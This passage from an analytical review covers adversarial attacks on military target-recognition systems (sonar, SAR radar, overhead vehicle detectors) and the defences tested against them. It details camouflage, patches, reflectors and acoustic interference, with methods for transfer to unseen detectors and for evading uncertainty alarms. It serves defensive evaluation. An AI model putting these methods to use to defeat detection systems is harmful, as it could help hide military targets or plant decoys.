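The method is closer to physics than an ordinary pixel attack, since a coating changes $\rho$ and a new shape changes $\theta$. But the attack was digital. A minelayer could change $\rho$ and $\theta$ only on the mine, not across the seabed, and could reduce $\Phi$ only by casting a shadow. A more realistic test would impose these limits and require one design to work from many directions.

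In *ROSAR*, Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) also made their attacks on a computer, but they used images that an underwater drone had recorded in the port of Leixões in Portugal. Their target was a detector of harbour walls. The research had EU funding and its authors worked in Portugal and Germany, so it is allied national work, though on a civilian subject.

The attack could change each pixel by a fixed share of its own brightness. The smallest share that made the detector miss or mislabel a wall averaged 1.07%. That is about two steps for a pixel with a brightness of 200, but only a tenth of a step for a shadow pixel with a brightness of 10. The attack therefore barely changed the shadows. Retraining on attacked images raised the average to 1.57%, but the detector then found only 54% of the objects in clean images, down from 82%. False detections also fell, from 76 to 15.

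In a second attack, Aubard, Antal and colleagues darkened some rows of the image to imitate the black lines that appeared when storm waves lifted the sonar out of the water. Dimming the rows by about 7% was enough, on average, for the attack to succeed. An opponent with an underwater loudspeaker would be more likely to add bright lines than dark ones. The team lists interference from data transmissions as a subject for later tests.

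### Misleading a passive sonar

Passive sonar software often turns sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is at each moment, and gives it to an image classifier. In a 2023 study from outside NATO, *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology attacked four such classifiers. They had full knowledge of the networks and used two public collections of ship recordings, ShipsEar and DeepShip.

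Without an attack, the classifiers were over 90% accurate on ShipsEar and about 78% accurate on DeepShip. The strongest attacks reduced accuracy to below 25% on ShipsEar and below 20% on DeepShip, and an iterated attack brought three of the four classifiers close to zero on DeepShip. The classifiers often mistook tankers for cargo ships. Using a more compact description of the sound made them more resistant to weak attacks, but their accuracy still fell below 30% under the strongest.

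The scores without an attack may be too high. The researchers cut the recordings into five-second pieces and used 70% for training and the rest for testing. If pieces of the same recording ended up in both sets, the test was easier than recognising a new ship. Other tests of passive recognition have found accuracy losses of ten points or more when the distance or seabed depth changes, according to *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025).

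The attack changed the spectrogram directly, without playing any sound into the water. A ship can add sound with a loudspeaker, but to make part of the spectrogram quieter it would have to cancel its own engine noise at the listener's position.

Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, dealt with this problem by calculating a sound instead of a picture. They worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School with funding from the US Navy's research office, so this is allied national work. In their scenario, a submarine at position $x_s$ makes a noise $g(t)$, and a separate loudspeaker at $x_i$ emits an interfering sound $f(t)$ so that a listening station will miss the submarine. A wave equation describes the sound pressure $u$ in the water:

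$$\frac{\partial^2u}{\partial t^2}=c^2\nabla^2u+f(t)\,\delta(x-x_i)+g(t)\,\delta(x-x_s).$$

Here $c$ is the speed of sound, $\nabla^2u$ describes how the pressure varies from place to place, and each $\delta$ stands for a small sound source. The software starts with a trial sound and calculates what reaches the station, the resulting spectrogram, and the network's confidence that a submarine is present. It then changes the sound to lower that confidence, removes any frequencies the loudspeaker can't produce, and repeats. Because sound waves add up, the software can calculate once how sound travels from the sources to the station and reuse the result, instead of running a slow, full simulation of the sea for every trial.

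Bassett and colleagues found effective interfering sounds for several kinds of network and under various physical conditions, with almost no visible change to the spectrogram. This makes the attack more plausible than one on the spectrogram alone, but it was tested only in simulation. The simulated sea was two-dimensional and had no surface or seabed, which would both reflect sound towards the station in shallow water. The attacker also needs the network's weights and the station's position. At 100 Hz, where the waves are 15 metres long, the attacker must know the distance between loudspeaker and station to within a few metres.

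A decoy that plays a recording of a submarine is much simpler, because it only adds sound and doesn't depend on the listener's exact position. A passive classifier that labels the sound "submarine" has recognised the recording correctly, so resistance to small perturbations would not help. Active sonar could expose the decoy, since a small loudspeaker does not return the long echo of a hull, but the decoy could imitate that echo by sending back a series of delayed copies of each pulse.

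## Which defences were tested

Allied laboratories have published few tests of ATR defences under attack, and most of those used radar images. The list of recommended defences is much longer. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a 2024 TNO overview focused on cyber security, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues sort about 30 of them by the stage at which developers apply them, from collecting data to updating the finished model. The overview is allied national work, and the researchers didn't test the defences themselves. They complain that many supposed breakthroughs are existing methods with small alterations.

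In public ATR research, some entries on the list are still only recommendations. One is to collect training data from different sources at unpredictable times. Large public image sets are often lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys an expired address can replace the picture behind it. Another is to have the model return a label without probabilities, which makes the model harder to copy. Brink and colleagues assume that users rarely need the probabilities, but an operator who sees "tank" without a score can't tell a clear sighting from a doubtful one.

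### An attacker who knows the defence

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a civilian study, defines an adaptive attack as one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Suppose a patch fools a detector in 80% of frames, and the defender starts blurring each frame before detection. The blur smears the patch's fine stripes, and the patch's success rate falls to 10%. Attackers who know about the blur can add it to the simulated views used to train a new patch and search for a pattern of larger blobs that survives it. If the new patch succeeds in 70% of frames, the defence has reduced the attack's success rate by 10 percentage points, rather than the 70 suggested by the original test.

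Brink and colleagues cite defensive distillation as an earlier defence that did well in its inventors' tests but that later researchers broke with stronger attacks. It trains a second network on the first one's probabilities. Other defences hide the gradient that an attacker needs. If software rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16, for example, brightening a pixel by one step usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attack makes no progress. The harmful image still exists, and an attacker can find it by leaving the rounding out of the gradient calculation, or by attacking a substitute model and relying on transfer.

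Testing a defence against an attacker who does not know how the system works is useful if the real opponent does not know either. In war, that ignorance may last only until the opponent captures a drone with its software intact.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs with correct labels. With $\theta$ for the model's weights and $S$ for the set of changes allowed to the attacker, the developer solves

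$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the change that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images. The software alternates between the two, so each attack targets the weaknesses that remain after the previous adjustment. A seven-step attack adds seven gradient calculations to each round, so training takes roughly eight times as long. The model learns to resist only changes in $S$. Brink and colleagues consider the choice of attacked examples the method's main difficulty and advise developers to repeat the training as new attacks appear.

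MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested the method on radar in 2018, in allied national work under a US Air Force contract. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, simulated an aircraft circling 715 objects, each a cylinder, a cone, a dome-topped cylinder or an hourglass shape. They generated 1,000 SAR images of each object. For adversarial training, they applied the fast gradient sign method to the received signal $s$, before the processor formed the image. If $g$ is the image processing and $\eta$ the change to the signal, the network trained on

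$$x'=g(s+\eta).$$

This is closer to a physical attack than editing pixels.

The team also tried two other kinds of training. In one, the network learned to estimate an object's orientation as well as its shape. In the other, called similarity embedding, it learned to give similar internal descriptions to images of objects with the same shape and a similar size and orientation. The researchers measured robustness with DeepFool, an iterated attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's output. They then divided the magnitude of that change by the magnitude of the image.

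| Training | Accuracy without attack | Smallest successful change, relative to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 2.01% |
| With orientation | 89.9% | 2.09% |
| With similarity | 92.1% | 2.04% |
| With orientation and similarity | 91.2% | 2.04% |
| Adversarial | 87.1% | 2.13% |
| Adversarial, with similarity | 88.9% | 2.24% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and forced the attacker to make changes about 6% larger. Adding similarity embedding raised this increase to 11% and recovered most of the lost accuracy. These gains are small, and the stated uncertainties (0.11 and 0.26 percentage points for the two adversarial methods) are about as large. One possible reason for the small gains is that the networks trained on altered signals, whereas DeepFool altered the finished images.

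The main results don't include accuracy under attack. A graph covering only the cone shows that accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger, but fell less for the network with both adversarial training and similarity embedding. DeepFool used each finished network's gradients, so the attacker knew the defended model. Goodwin and colleagues left for later work attacks designed specifically to counter hardened networks. They also planned to simulate bolts, grooves and antennas, because a faint change across the whole signal may not match anything an opponent could build.

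Two American studies from 2020, both allied national work, used adversarial training mainly against problems not caused by an opponent. In *Advanced techniques for robust SAR ATR*, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial training improved performance by up to 10% under conditions unlike those in training. It also recovered up to 40% of accuracy that the network would otherwise have lost to phase noise (errors in the recorded timing of the waves). More complex networks gained more. According to a co-author's slides, Majumder's *Adversarial ML Radar Literature* (2024), the team generated attacks by altering finished MSTAR images and by altering simulated radar signals before forming images from them.

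Both figures are best cases, but they show that hardening need not make a model worse in natural conditions. The training may have carried over because phase errors, like pixel attacks, spread faint disturbances across the whole image. Haze instead removes contrast, and the same training could harm performance there.

Majumder also lists a 2020 SPIE study of adversarial training on SAR images. Because networks trained on simulated vehicles often misclassify real ones, the researchers altered simulated images until a classifier failed, then trained on the altered and original images together. They hoped the wider range would also cover real vehicles. The abstract gives no accuracy figures. A good result would show that the training helps a network cope with the difference between simulated and measured images, but it would be little evidence of resistance to an attack.

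Much larger gains came from the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory, again in allied national work. In *FACTUAL*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) made two attacked versions of each of 27,000 MSTAR training images. One had pixel changes of up to 8 brightness steps, and the other had three simulated reflectors on the vehicle. The network first learned to group images by vehicle type, whether attacked or not. A final layer then learned to name the groups.

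With ordinary training, the network recognised 99.6% of clean images and 44.5% of attacked ones. The new method raised these figures to 99.7% and 94.4%. The defended network recognised 89.6% of images under the pixel attack alone, so if half the attacked images had reflectors, it must have recognised about 99% of those.

There are good reasons to doubt the 94.4%. The attacked test images were new, but the attacks were of the same two kinds as in training, and Wang and colleagues don't state whether they recalculated the attacks against the finished network. The 44.5% also looks high for an undefended model. In other tests by the same group, three reflectors cut undefended classifiers' accuracy to about 13% on average, and an iterated attack of 8 steps usually cuts it to less than that. The test attacks may therefore have been weak, or made for a different network. The study's comparison network,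 a smaller one with standard adversarial training, scored 60.47% both with and without the attack. This is suspicious, because even a well-defended network usually misclassifies some additional images under attack.

Retraining can worsen detection much more with other sensors. In the ROSAR sonar experiment, it made the detector miss many more objects in clean images.

### Cleaning the input

Defenders can try to remove the attack from an image before the model processes it, instead of changing the model. Feature squeezing, one of the methods in TNO's overview, reduces the number of colours and smooths out differences between neighbouring pixels. For example, software might sort the 256 brightness levels into bands 32 levels wide and replace each pixel's value with the middle of its band. An attack that changes every pixel by 8 levels then has no effect on about three quarters of them, because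 they stay in the same band. The others cross into the next band and change by 32 levels, four times the original change. An attacker who knows about the bands can concentrate on the pixels near their edges.

Another method passes the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it from what it has learned about normal images. All such methods discard information. They may remove a tank that covers only a few pixels as well as the attack, so Brink and colleagues advise testing how much useful detail they discard. No allied laboratory appears to have published such a test on military images.

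Defenders can try to find and erase the suspicious area that contains a patch. Liezenga and colleagues describe three common approaches and their weaknesses. The first smooths areas that look like noise, but works poorly against natural-looking patches. The second uses a separate network trained to outline patches, which has difficulty with kinds that were not in its training data. The third looks for areas with an unusual amount of detail, and needs clean images from the same setting as a baseline. With a threshold set on street scenes, the software might class a camouflage net as a patch and erase the vehicle under it.

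The civilian comparison *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested several of these methods against adaptive attackers. The attackers easily bypassed SAC, which uses a network trained to outline patches, but PAD was largely unaffected. PAD looks for areas that are largely unrelated to their surroundings and differ from them in texture, and a patch without those properties tends to be a weaker attack. This reasoning applies less well to adversarial camouflage, which covers most of a vehicle and leaves no small, foreign-looking area to find.

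DIFFender, which rebuilds images with a random process, was more robust than the similar NutNet because the randomness made attacks harder to train. This protection is weaker than PAD's because an attacker with enough computing time can average over many random runs, as patch designers do over many camera angles.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), also civilian, notes that a lack of shared patch datasets holds back work on detecting patches, and that defences are vulnerable to patches unlike those in their training data. This problem is likely to be worse for armed forces, because an enemy will keep its patches secret until it uses them.

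### Raising an alarm

A defender may settle for knowing that an image is suspicious, and leave the decision to an analyst. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, tested this against their own reflector attack, in allied national work funded by the US Army Research Laboratory. They used Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight is a range of plausible values instead of a single number. The software classifies the image $T$ times, drawing new weights each time, and measures how much the answers disagree:

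$$u(x)=H\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i\right)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}H(p_i).$$

$p_i$ is the list of probabilities from run $i$, and $H$ is entropy, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. If one run gives a T-72 100% and another gives a BMP-2 100%, the average is split evenly and $u$ is 0.69. If both runs give each vehicle 50%, the image is ambiguous, but $u$ is zero because their probabilities are the same. The method relies on differences between runs, which should be greater for images unlike those in training.

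Without an attack, the three networks tested were 97% to 98% accurate. One reflector reduced their accuracy to between 38% and 48%, and three reduced it to between 8% and 17%. When the alarm was set to go off on 10% of clean images, it caught 66% to 86% of the attacked ones. When it was set to go off on 20% of clean images, it caught 81% to 92%.

Detecting an attack doesn't restore the correct label, and false alarms take up analysts' time. If 10 images in 1,000 are attacked, the setting with a 10% false-alarm rate flags seven to nine of them along with about 99 clean ones. To speed up the analysts' check, the software also marks the pixels that most influenced the answer. Marking 10 of the image's 7,744 pixels covered 24% to 74% of the reflectors, and marking 100 covered 69% to 94%.

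The reflectors in this test were designed only to cause a wrong label. An attacker who knew about the alarm could also try to keep it quiet, by choosing reflectors $r$ that maximise

$$L(x+r,y)-\lambda\,u(x+r),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight to give to avoiding suspicion. Ye and colleagues didn't test this, so the 66% to 86% applies to an opponent who is unaware of the alarm. The same is true of the network that Doom and colleagues trained to separate real from spoofed vehicles, and of TNO's software for finding poisoned training images, which looks for areas that an autoencoder rebuilds badly. A poisoner who knew this could choose a trigger that it rebuilds well, such as an ordinary road sign.

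### Combining models and sensors

If three models each misclassify 10% of images independently, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. Attacks undermine this independence, because one altered image may mislead all three. In the CNIT radar experiment, images made to fool one network did less harm to four others, which favours voting. Oveis and colleagues describe the same laboratory's defence of ship recognition, which combines several networks with the explanation method LIME. But an attacker who knows that the networks vote can target them all at once by raising their average loss. FFI did this with its naval camouflage and partly succeeded. Voting also multiplies the computing load, which matters on a small drone.

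It is harder to fool different sensors at once than different models. Stripes on a truck barely affect radar, and a reflector chosen for its radar echo may not affect a model that analyses photographs. How much this helps depends on how the system combines the sensors. Suppose a tank's camouflage hides it from the camera software 60% of the time, its reflectors hide it from the radar software 50% of the time, and the two fail independently. If the system reports a tank when either sensor finds one, it will detect this tank 70% of the time. If it reports a tank only when both sensors find one, that falls to 20%.

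The rule that works better against hidden targets works worse against decoys. A false tank that deceives the camera software 60% of the time and the radar software 50% of the time gets onto the target list 80% of the time if either detection is enough, and 30% of the time if both are required. A commander therefore has to decide whether it is worse to miss a real target or list a false one, and an opponent who knows the rule can use it to choose between hiding and using decoys.

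*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025), a civilian maritime study, describes an attack on several sources at once. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The researchers placed false AIS messages to match real radar and camera detections of a small object such as a buoy, and a basic system that combined all three sources could still misidentify the object. The researchers treat fusion as a starting point for further protection. No allied laboratory appears to have published a test of sensor fusion against a coordinated attack on military target recognition.

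### Certified methods

Certified methods avoid the question of what the attacker knows, because a proof covers every attack within its stated limits. Besides randomised smoothing, one way to get a guarantee is to restrict how strongly a network can amplify changes to its input. Parseval networks, which Brink and colleagues call promising but computationally expensive, use this restriction during training. If a change of size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ can move the network's list of raw scores by at most $K\lVert\delta\rVert$, and the top score leads the next by $m$, then no change smaller than

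$$r=\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

can alter the label. With a lead of 1 and $K=1$, that is about 0.71. Lowering $K$ widens the safe zone only if the lead doesn't shrink as well. It often does, because a network that responds weakly to an attack also responds weakly to the difference between a tank and a truck.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), a civilian survey, describes DetectorGuard, a defence against patches. DetectorGuard checks an ordinary detector with a second program, which looks for signs of an object in each part of the image using a method that a small patch can disturb only locally. If the program finds signs of an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alarm. For some objects, researchers can prove that no patch within the stated limits will hide the object without setting off the alarm, even if the attacker knows exactly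 how the defence works. When there is no attack, DetectorGuard performs almost the same as the ordinary detector.

The proof covers only attacks that hide an object, so an attack could still get a tank labelled "truck". It also doesn't cover a pattern over the whole hull, which exceeds the size limit. No allied test of a certified defence on military images appears to be public.

### Which attackers adapted

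The next table compares the main tests. "Yes" means that the attack took account of the finished, defended model. All the tests are national work by allied countries, except the civilian patch comparison in the last row.

| Defence | Sensor | Attack | Result | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with similarity, Goodwin and colleagues | Simulated SAR | Smallest successful pixel change | Change had to be 11% larger; clean accuracy fell from 89.6% to 88.9% | Yes |
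| Adversarial training, Inkawhich and colleagues | SAR | Phase noise | Up to 40% of accuracy recovered | No attacker |
| Adversarial training with grouping, Wang and colleagues | SAR | Pixel changes and three simulated reflectors | Accuracy under attack rose from 44.5% to 94.4% | Not stated |
| Adversarial training, University of Strathclyde | Micro-Doppler radar | Changes to cadence-velocity diagrams | Accuracy under attack rose from 27% and 58% to about 80% | Yes |
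| Uncertainty alarm, Ye and colleagues | SAR | One to three simulated reflectors | 66–86% caught at 10% false alarms | No |
| Spoofing detector, Doom and colleagues | SAR | Simulated false vehicles | Over 99.9% accuracy | No |
| Search for poisoned images, Liezenga and colleagues | Camera | Squares in training images | Score of 0.94, where guessing gives 0.5 | No |
| Patch removal with PAD and SAC | Camera | Patches | PAD largely unaffected, SAC easily bypassed | Yes |

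The highest scores come from tests in which the attacker did not adapt to the defence, or may not have. This would be expected if adaptation matters, but the tests differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to it. The Strathclyde result is probably the most informative figure for accuracy under attack, although it concerns people walking and sitting down, and the attack was digital.

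### Protecting the whole system

STO-MP-IST-190-28, the NATO paper from Johns Hopkins APL that described the "teddy bear" backdoor, argues for protecting the whole system instead of the network alone. The case for this is strong because many attacks can succeed without defeating the network's defences. To alter a drone's video, an intruder needs access to the link between camera and software. Adding a cryptographic signature to each frame at the camera, and rejecting frames that don't match, closes that route without any retraining. Controlling who supplies data and models similarly protects against poisoning. A tracker can also compare frames and alert an operator when an object's label changes from tank to truck and back within a second.

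Each measure misses some attacks. The signature on a frame is valid even if the frame shows a tank with a patch on it, and the tracker won't detect a pattern that causes the same error in every frame. Combining the measures is a well-founded recommendation because the attacker then has to get through all of them, but no public NATO test appears to have measured such a combination under attack.

Brink and colleagues similarly accept that no defence of the finished product will be perfect. They recommend making an attack difficult enough to deter the expected opponent. This requires working out the opponent's goals, abilities and knowledge, and whether they will only observe the system or also interfere with it. For missile defence, Goodwin and colleagues describe an opponent with unusual power over the training data. A defender learns what enemy missiles look like on radar partly by watching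 the enemy's test flights, so the enemy could stage those flights to mistrain the software.

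## Comparison with civilian research

Civilian researchers usually publish their models, images and attack software, so others can repeat an experiment and try to refute its result. Defence laboratories can rarely publish theirs, which makes civilian findings a useful check on allied ones. However, much of the open research on attacks against radar recognition comes from a Chinese military university, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT).

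### Small changes to pixels

RobustBench is a public ranking of classifiers hardened against attack. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. The program AutoAttack tries several white-box and black-box attacks on each model. One model published in 2020 labels 88.3% of clean pictures and 60.0% of attacked ones correctly, and at least 32 models rank above it. By early 2025 the best model had passed 70% on attacked pictures. A classifier without hardening usually gets almost none of them right.

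In allied tests, small changes greatly reduced the accuracy of undefended models, though by varying amounts. Changes of less than 3 steps reduced the American graph network's accuracy on radar images from 99% to 12%, while changes of about 5 steps left the Italian network with 46% accuracy.

NUDT's scattering-model study suggests that such differences are normal. Peng and colleagues ran the same iterated pixel attack on eight networks, using 1,000 radar images that all eight had classified correctly. With a budget of about 1.4 steps, the attack made one network misclassify 5% of the images and two others misclassify all of them. A laboratory that tests a single network could therefore conclude that radar recognition is either robust or highly vulnerable, depending on which network it chose.

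### Attacks built on one model and used on another

Civilian researchers have made camouflage that transfers well between detectors. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage Through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a pattern for a whole car and addresses two problems in training a pattern on many simulated views. The work was funded partly through China's Sun Yat-sen University.

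A distant car covers few pixels, so each view updates only scattered points of the pattern. The software therefore copies each update to nearby points on the car's surface.

The other problem is that views can conflict. A change that hides the car from the front may expose it from the side, and averaging the two updates cancels much of both. The software sorts the views by how well the detector still finds the car, starting with the view in which the attack is weakest. If $g_i$ is the update that view $i$ calls for, the software removes the part that overlaps with earlier views:

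$$g_i^{\perp}=g_i-\sum_{j<i}\frac{g_i\cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\lVert g_j^{\perp}\rVert^2}\,g_j^{\perp}.$$

It then averages the results. Suppose the pattern has only two adjustable colours, and the update is $(1, 0)$ for the hardest view and $(-0.8, 0.6)$ for an easier one. A plain average gives $(0.1, 0.3)$, which does little for the hardest view. The method changes the second update to $(0, 0.6)$, so the average becomes $(0.5, 0.3)$. This helps the hardest view much more, although it sets the easier one back slightly.

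Liang and colleagues trained the pattern against YOLOv3 and then tested it on five other detectors. The next table gives average precision for a simulated Audi, averaged over views from all sides and eight heights.

| Detector | Ordinary car | Camouflaged car |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, used in training | 90.2% | 2.2% |
| DETR | 97.6% | 6.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7% | 14.6% |
| YOLOX | 95.3% | 22.7% |
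| Mask R-CNN | 97.7% | 28.1% |
| PVT | 90.4% | 28.3% |

The pattern also worked in simulated fog, rain and darkness. It was weakest at ground level, where the unpainted tyres were visible, but even there YOLOv3 scored only 12.5%. A pattern over the whole surface thus avoids much of the loss of effectiveness that APL found with flat patches at steep angles.

All six detectors were trained on the same public image dataset. The allied results from Fraunhofer and FFI suggest that shared training data helps attacks transfer between detectors, so the table probably overstates how well the pattern would work against an opponent's own detector.

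Reflector attacks do not always transfer well between networks trained on the same data. In the scattering-model study, Peng and colleagues began with 100 random arrangements of simulated reflectors on each vehicle or its shadow and improved them in up to 90 steps, sometimes accepting a worse arrangement to avoid getting stuck. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, attacks with one reflector succeeded on 54% of images on average, those with two on 77% and those with three on 87%. On other networks trained on the same radar data, the average for the three-reflector images fell to 26%. The allied reflector study did not test transfer.

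### From simulated radar images to real ones

An opponent may have neither the defender's network nor the defender's radar images, but can simulate radar images of its own tanks. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the NUDT group tested how effective an attack based on such simulations would be, using 1,345 pairs of simulated and real images from the SAMPLE dataset.

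The team trained a substitute network only on the simulated images, calculated pixel changes for them, and added those changes to the matching real images. It then tested the altered images on eleven networks trained on real images. Each pixel could change by up to 16 steps, twice the limit in the RobustBench test. The best of six standard attacks succeeded on 42.5% of images, averaged over the eleven networks. The best result was 79.5% when the substitute was trained on real images instead.

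The group then found a way to improve the substitute without seeing any real image. It estimated how well an attack would transfer with the score

$$Q=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L^*(x+n),\nabla_x L^*(x)\big)+\cos\big(\nabla_x L^*(x),\nabla_x L(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the original substitute's loss, $L^*$ the improved one's, $x$ a simulated image and $n$ random noise. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. The noisy copy stands in for the real image. The first term rewards a network whose gradient changes little between the two, while the second keeps it close to the original network. The team first retrained the substitute's weights using the first term, then adjusted two settings of its design to raise $Q$.

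This raised the success rate of a basic iterated attack from 25% to 47% with one substitute, from 18% to 46% with another, and from 39% to 53% with a third. The strongest combinations reached about 58%, so keeping the real images secret only partly protects the defender.

A substitute model that recognises real vehicles better does not necessarily produce better attacks. Training one on simulated images with added noise raised its accuracy on real images from 66% to 91%, but the success rate of its attacks fell from 25% to 18%.

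These attacks had several advantages an opponent might lack. Each simulated image showed the same vehicle from the same angle as the real one, so the changes were already in the right place. The eleven networks had also trained on the images the team later attacked, because the dataset was too small to set some aside. Transfer became harder when the attacker's and defender's networks trained on different random parts of the data. The pixel changes were also digital. In a smaller test with three simulated reflectors on 100 images, the improved substitute raised the success rate from 26% to 35%.

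No allied laboratory appears to have published the same experiment. RAND's test of attackers with different amounts of knowledge is the closest, but it used everyday pictures, for which substitute data is easy to find. The NUDT results suggest that an attacker working from simulated radar images would be less effective, but still effective enough to be a concern.

### Printed patches over a street and a car park

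*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), from Incheon National University in South Korea, compares digital and printed patches meant to hide cars from a drone. The digital results are new, but the table of printed results cites the 2021 Australian trial by Du and colleagues and has the same scores and frame counts. The evidence from real cameras is therefore five years old, and the 2026 paper does not independently confirm it.

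Du and colleagues trained a YOLOv3 detector on overhead pictures of cars and calculated patches with full knowledge of its weights. One design was a 119 by 84 cm print for a car's roof. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide, laid on the ground around the car. They filmed a street from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The table gives the detector's average score for each car with the patch, divided by its score without one. A value of 0.25 means that the patch removed three quarters of the score.

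| Car and place | Conditions | Roof patch | Ground strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, street | Parked, sun | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Grey, street | Parked, shade | 0.26 | Not tested |
| Grey, street | Moving, sun and shade | 0.34 | Not tested |
| White, street | Parked, sun | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| White, street | Parked, shade | 0.20 | Not tested |
| White, street | Moving, sun and shade | 0.29 | Not tested |
| Grey, car park | Parked, sun | 0.51 | Not tested |
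| White, car park | Parked, sun | 0.75 | Not tested |
| Blue, car park | Parked, shade | 0.21 | Not tested |

If a car normally scores 0.9 and the display shows everything above 0.5, the car disappears from the display at a ratio of 0.25 but not at 0.75. On average, the roof patch would hide every car on the street but not the white one in the car park. The blue car was easier to hide because its score was lower before the attack.

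The trial had no printed control. In the digital tests, random patterns on car roofs in the car park reduced scores by 51%, about twice the 25% drop that the printed patch caused for the white car there. The printed patch may therefore have lowered that car's score only by covering part of the roof. The attackers also trained each patch on hundreds of pictures of the place where they would use it, taken from the same height, which a tank crew on the move could not do.

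Woo and Lee's digital tests covered only the street. They added a version with strips on just two sides of the car, and measured both the average reduction in the detector's score and its mean average precision (mAP):

| Position | Reduction in score, random pattern | Reduction in score, optimised | mAP, random pattern | mAP, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 29% | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| Ground, three strips | 21% | 86% | 27% | 7% |
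| Ground, two strips | 16% | 67% | 40% | 11% |

Without a patch, mAP was 56%. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the optimised patterns rather than to covering the car. The reductions in score support this, but the mAP results for the roof do not, because a random pattern accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost there.

The paper's conclusion about weather also depends on the metric. Woo and Lee trained some patches with simulated rain, snow and fog and concluded that this did not help, because scores fell less with those patches. But the training did help as measured by mAP, which was lower with the weather-trained patches in every position, both in ordinary test pictures and in those with simulated weather.

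Limiting abrupt colour changes had a larger effect. For the three strips, the attack reduced scores by 33% without such a limit and by 81% with a moderate one. A very strict limit made the pattern almost a single colour, and the reduction fell to 47%.

Three strips on the ground did best in the digital test, but when the designs were printed, the roof patch did better on both cars used to test the two designs. A roof patch moves with the car, whereas ground strips work only if the car parks in the right place between them. Two cars are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason to test positions in the field.

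RAND's printed patches on a Jeep stopped working above about 30 metres, while the Australian ones worked at 40 and sometimes at 60. These results may not conflict, because the distance at which a patch works depends on its size and on the camera. The civilian evidence still covers only distances much shorter than those at which a military drone might start searching. Liang and colleagues tested their camouflage outside the simulator only on 1:24 scale models, where it was less effective than in simulation.

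### What practical limits cost the attacker

Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, measured how much less effective an adversarial pattern becomes when it has to be easy to make and use. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, and the laboratory partly funded the study, so it is allied national work.

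Researchers designed patterns for computer models of cars and placed the cars on overhead photographs. The patterns had to fool three detectors at once, and the researchers knew the weights of all three. One limit was to build the pattern from blocks about 15 cm across, which a crew could make from stickers. Others were to leave the windows and certain other parts clear, and to use only five colours, taken from the background.

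They also changed the vehicles' shape by pushing parts of the surface outwards. Their success rate is the number of vehicles that the detectors found before the change but missed after it, minus the number that became visible only after it, divided by all those found before. One renderer produced the images for designing the attacks, and a second, more realistic one produced a further test set:

| Change to the vehicle | Success, first renderer | Success, more realistic renderer |
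|---|---|---|
| Any pattern, anywhere | 96% | 70% |
| 15 cm blocks | 95% | 64% |
| Windows and other parts clear | 76% | 44% |
| Blocks, five fixed colours, parts clear | 13% | 45% |
| Random blocks in fixed colours | 3% | 20% |
| Shape only | 90% | 79% |
| Shape, with blocks in fixed colours | 89% | 78% |

Restricting the pattern to large blocks weakens the attack only slightly, which helps a crew applying it with coloured stickers. Leaving the windows clear weakens it more. The effect of using fixed colours is uncertain, because the practical pattern nearly failed in the first renderer but did as well as other patterns with clear windows in the second. The detectors had trained on images from the first renderer and recognised ordinary cars there almost perfectly, which may have made them harder to mislead.

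In the more realistic images, changing the vehicle's shape worked better than any pattern, but it required moving parts of the surface by up to 40% of the vehicle's width, or 80 cm on a vehicle 2 metres wide. Combining the shape change with a pattern halved that limit to 40 cm with hardly any loss of effect. Armies already hang screens and cages on vehicles, so a tank crew might make such changes more easily than a car owner.

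None of this work involved a real vehicle. The detectors' average precision on real photographs was only 49% to 64%, so the success rates may not apply to a detector trained on real photographs. The result points in the same direction as Fraunhofer's digital tests, in which patches limited to military colours and angular shapes had little effect.

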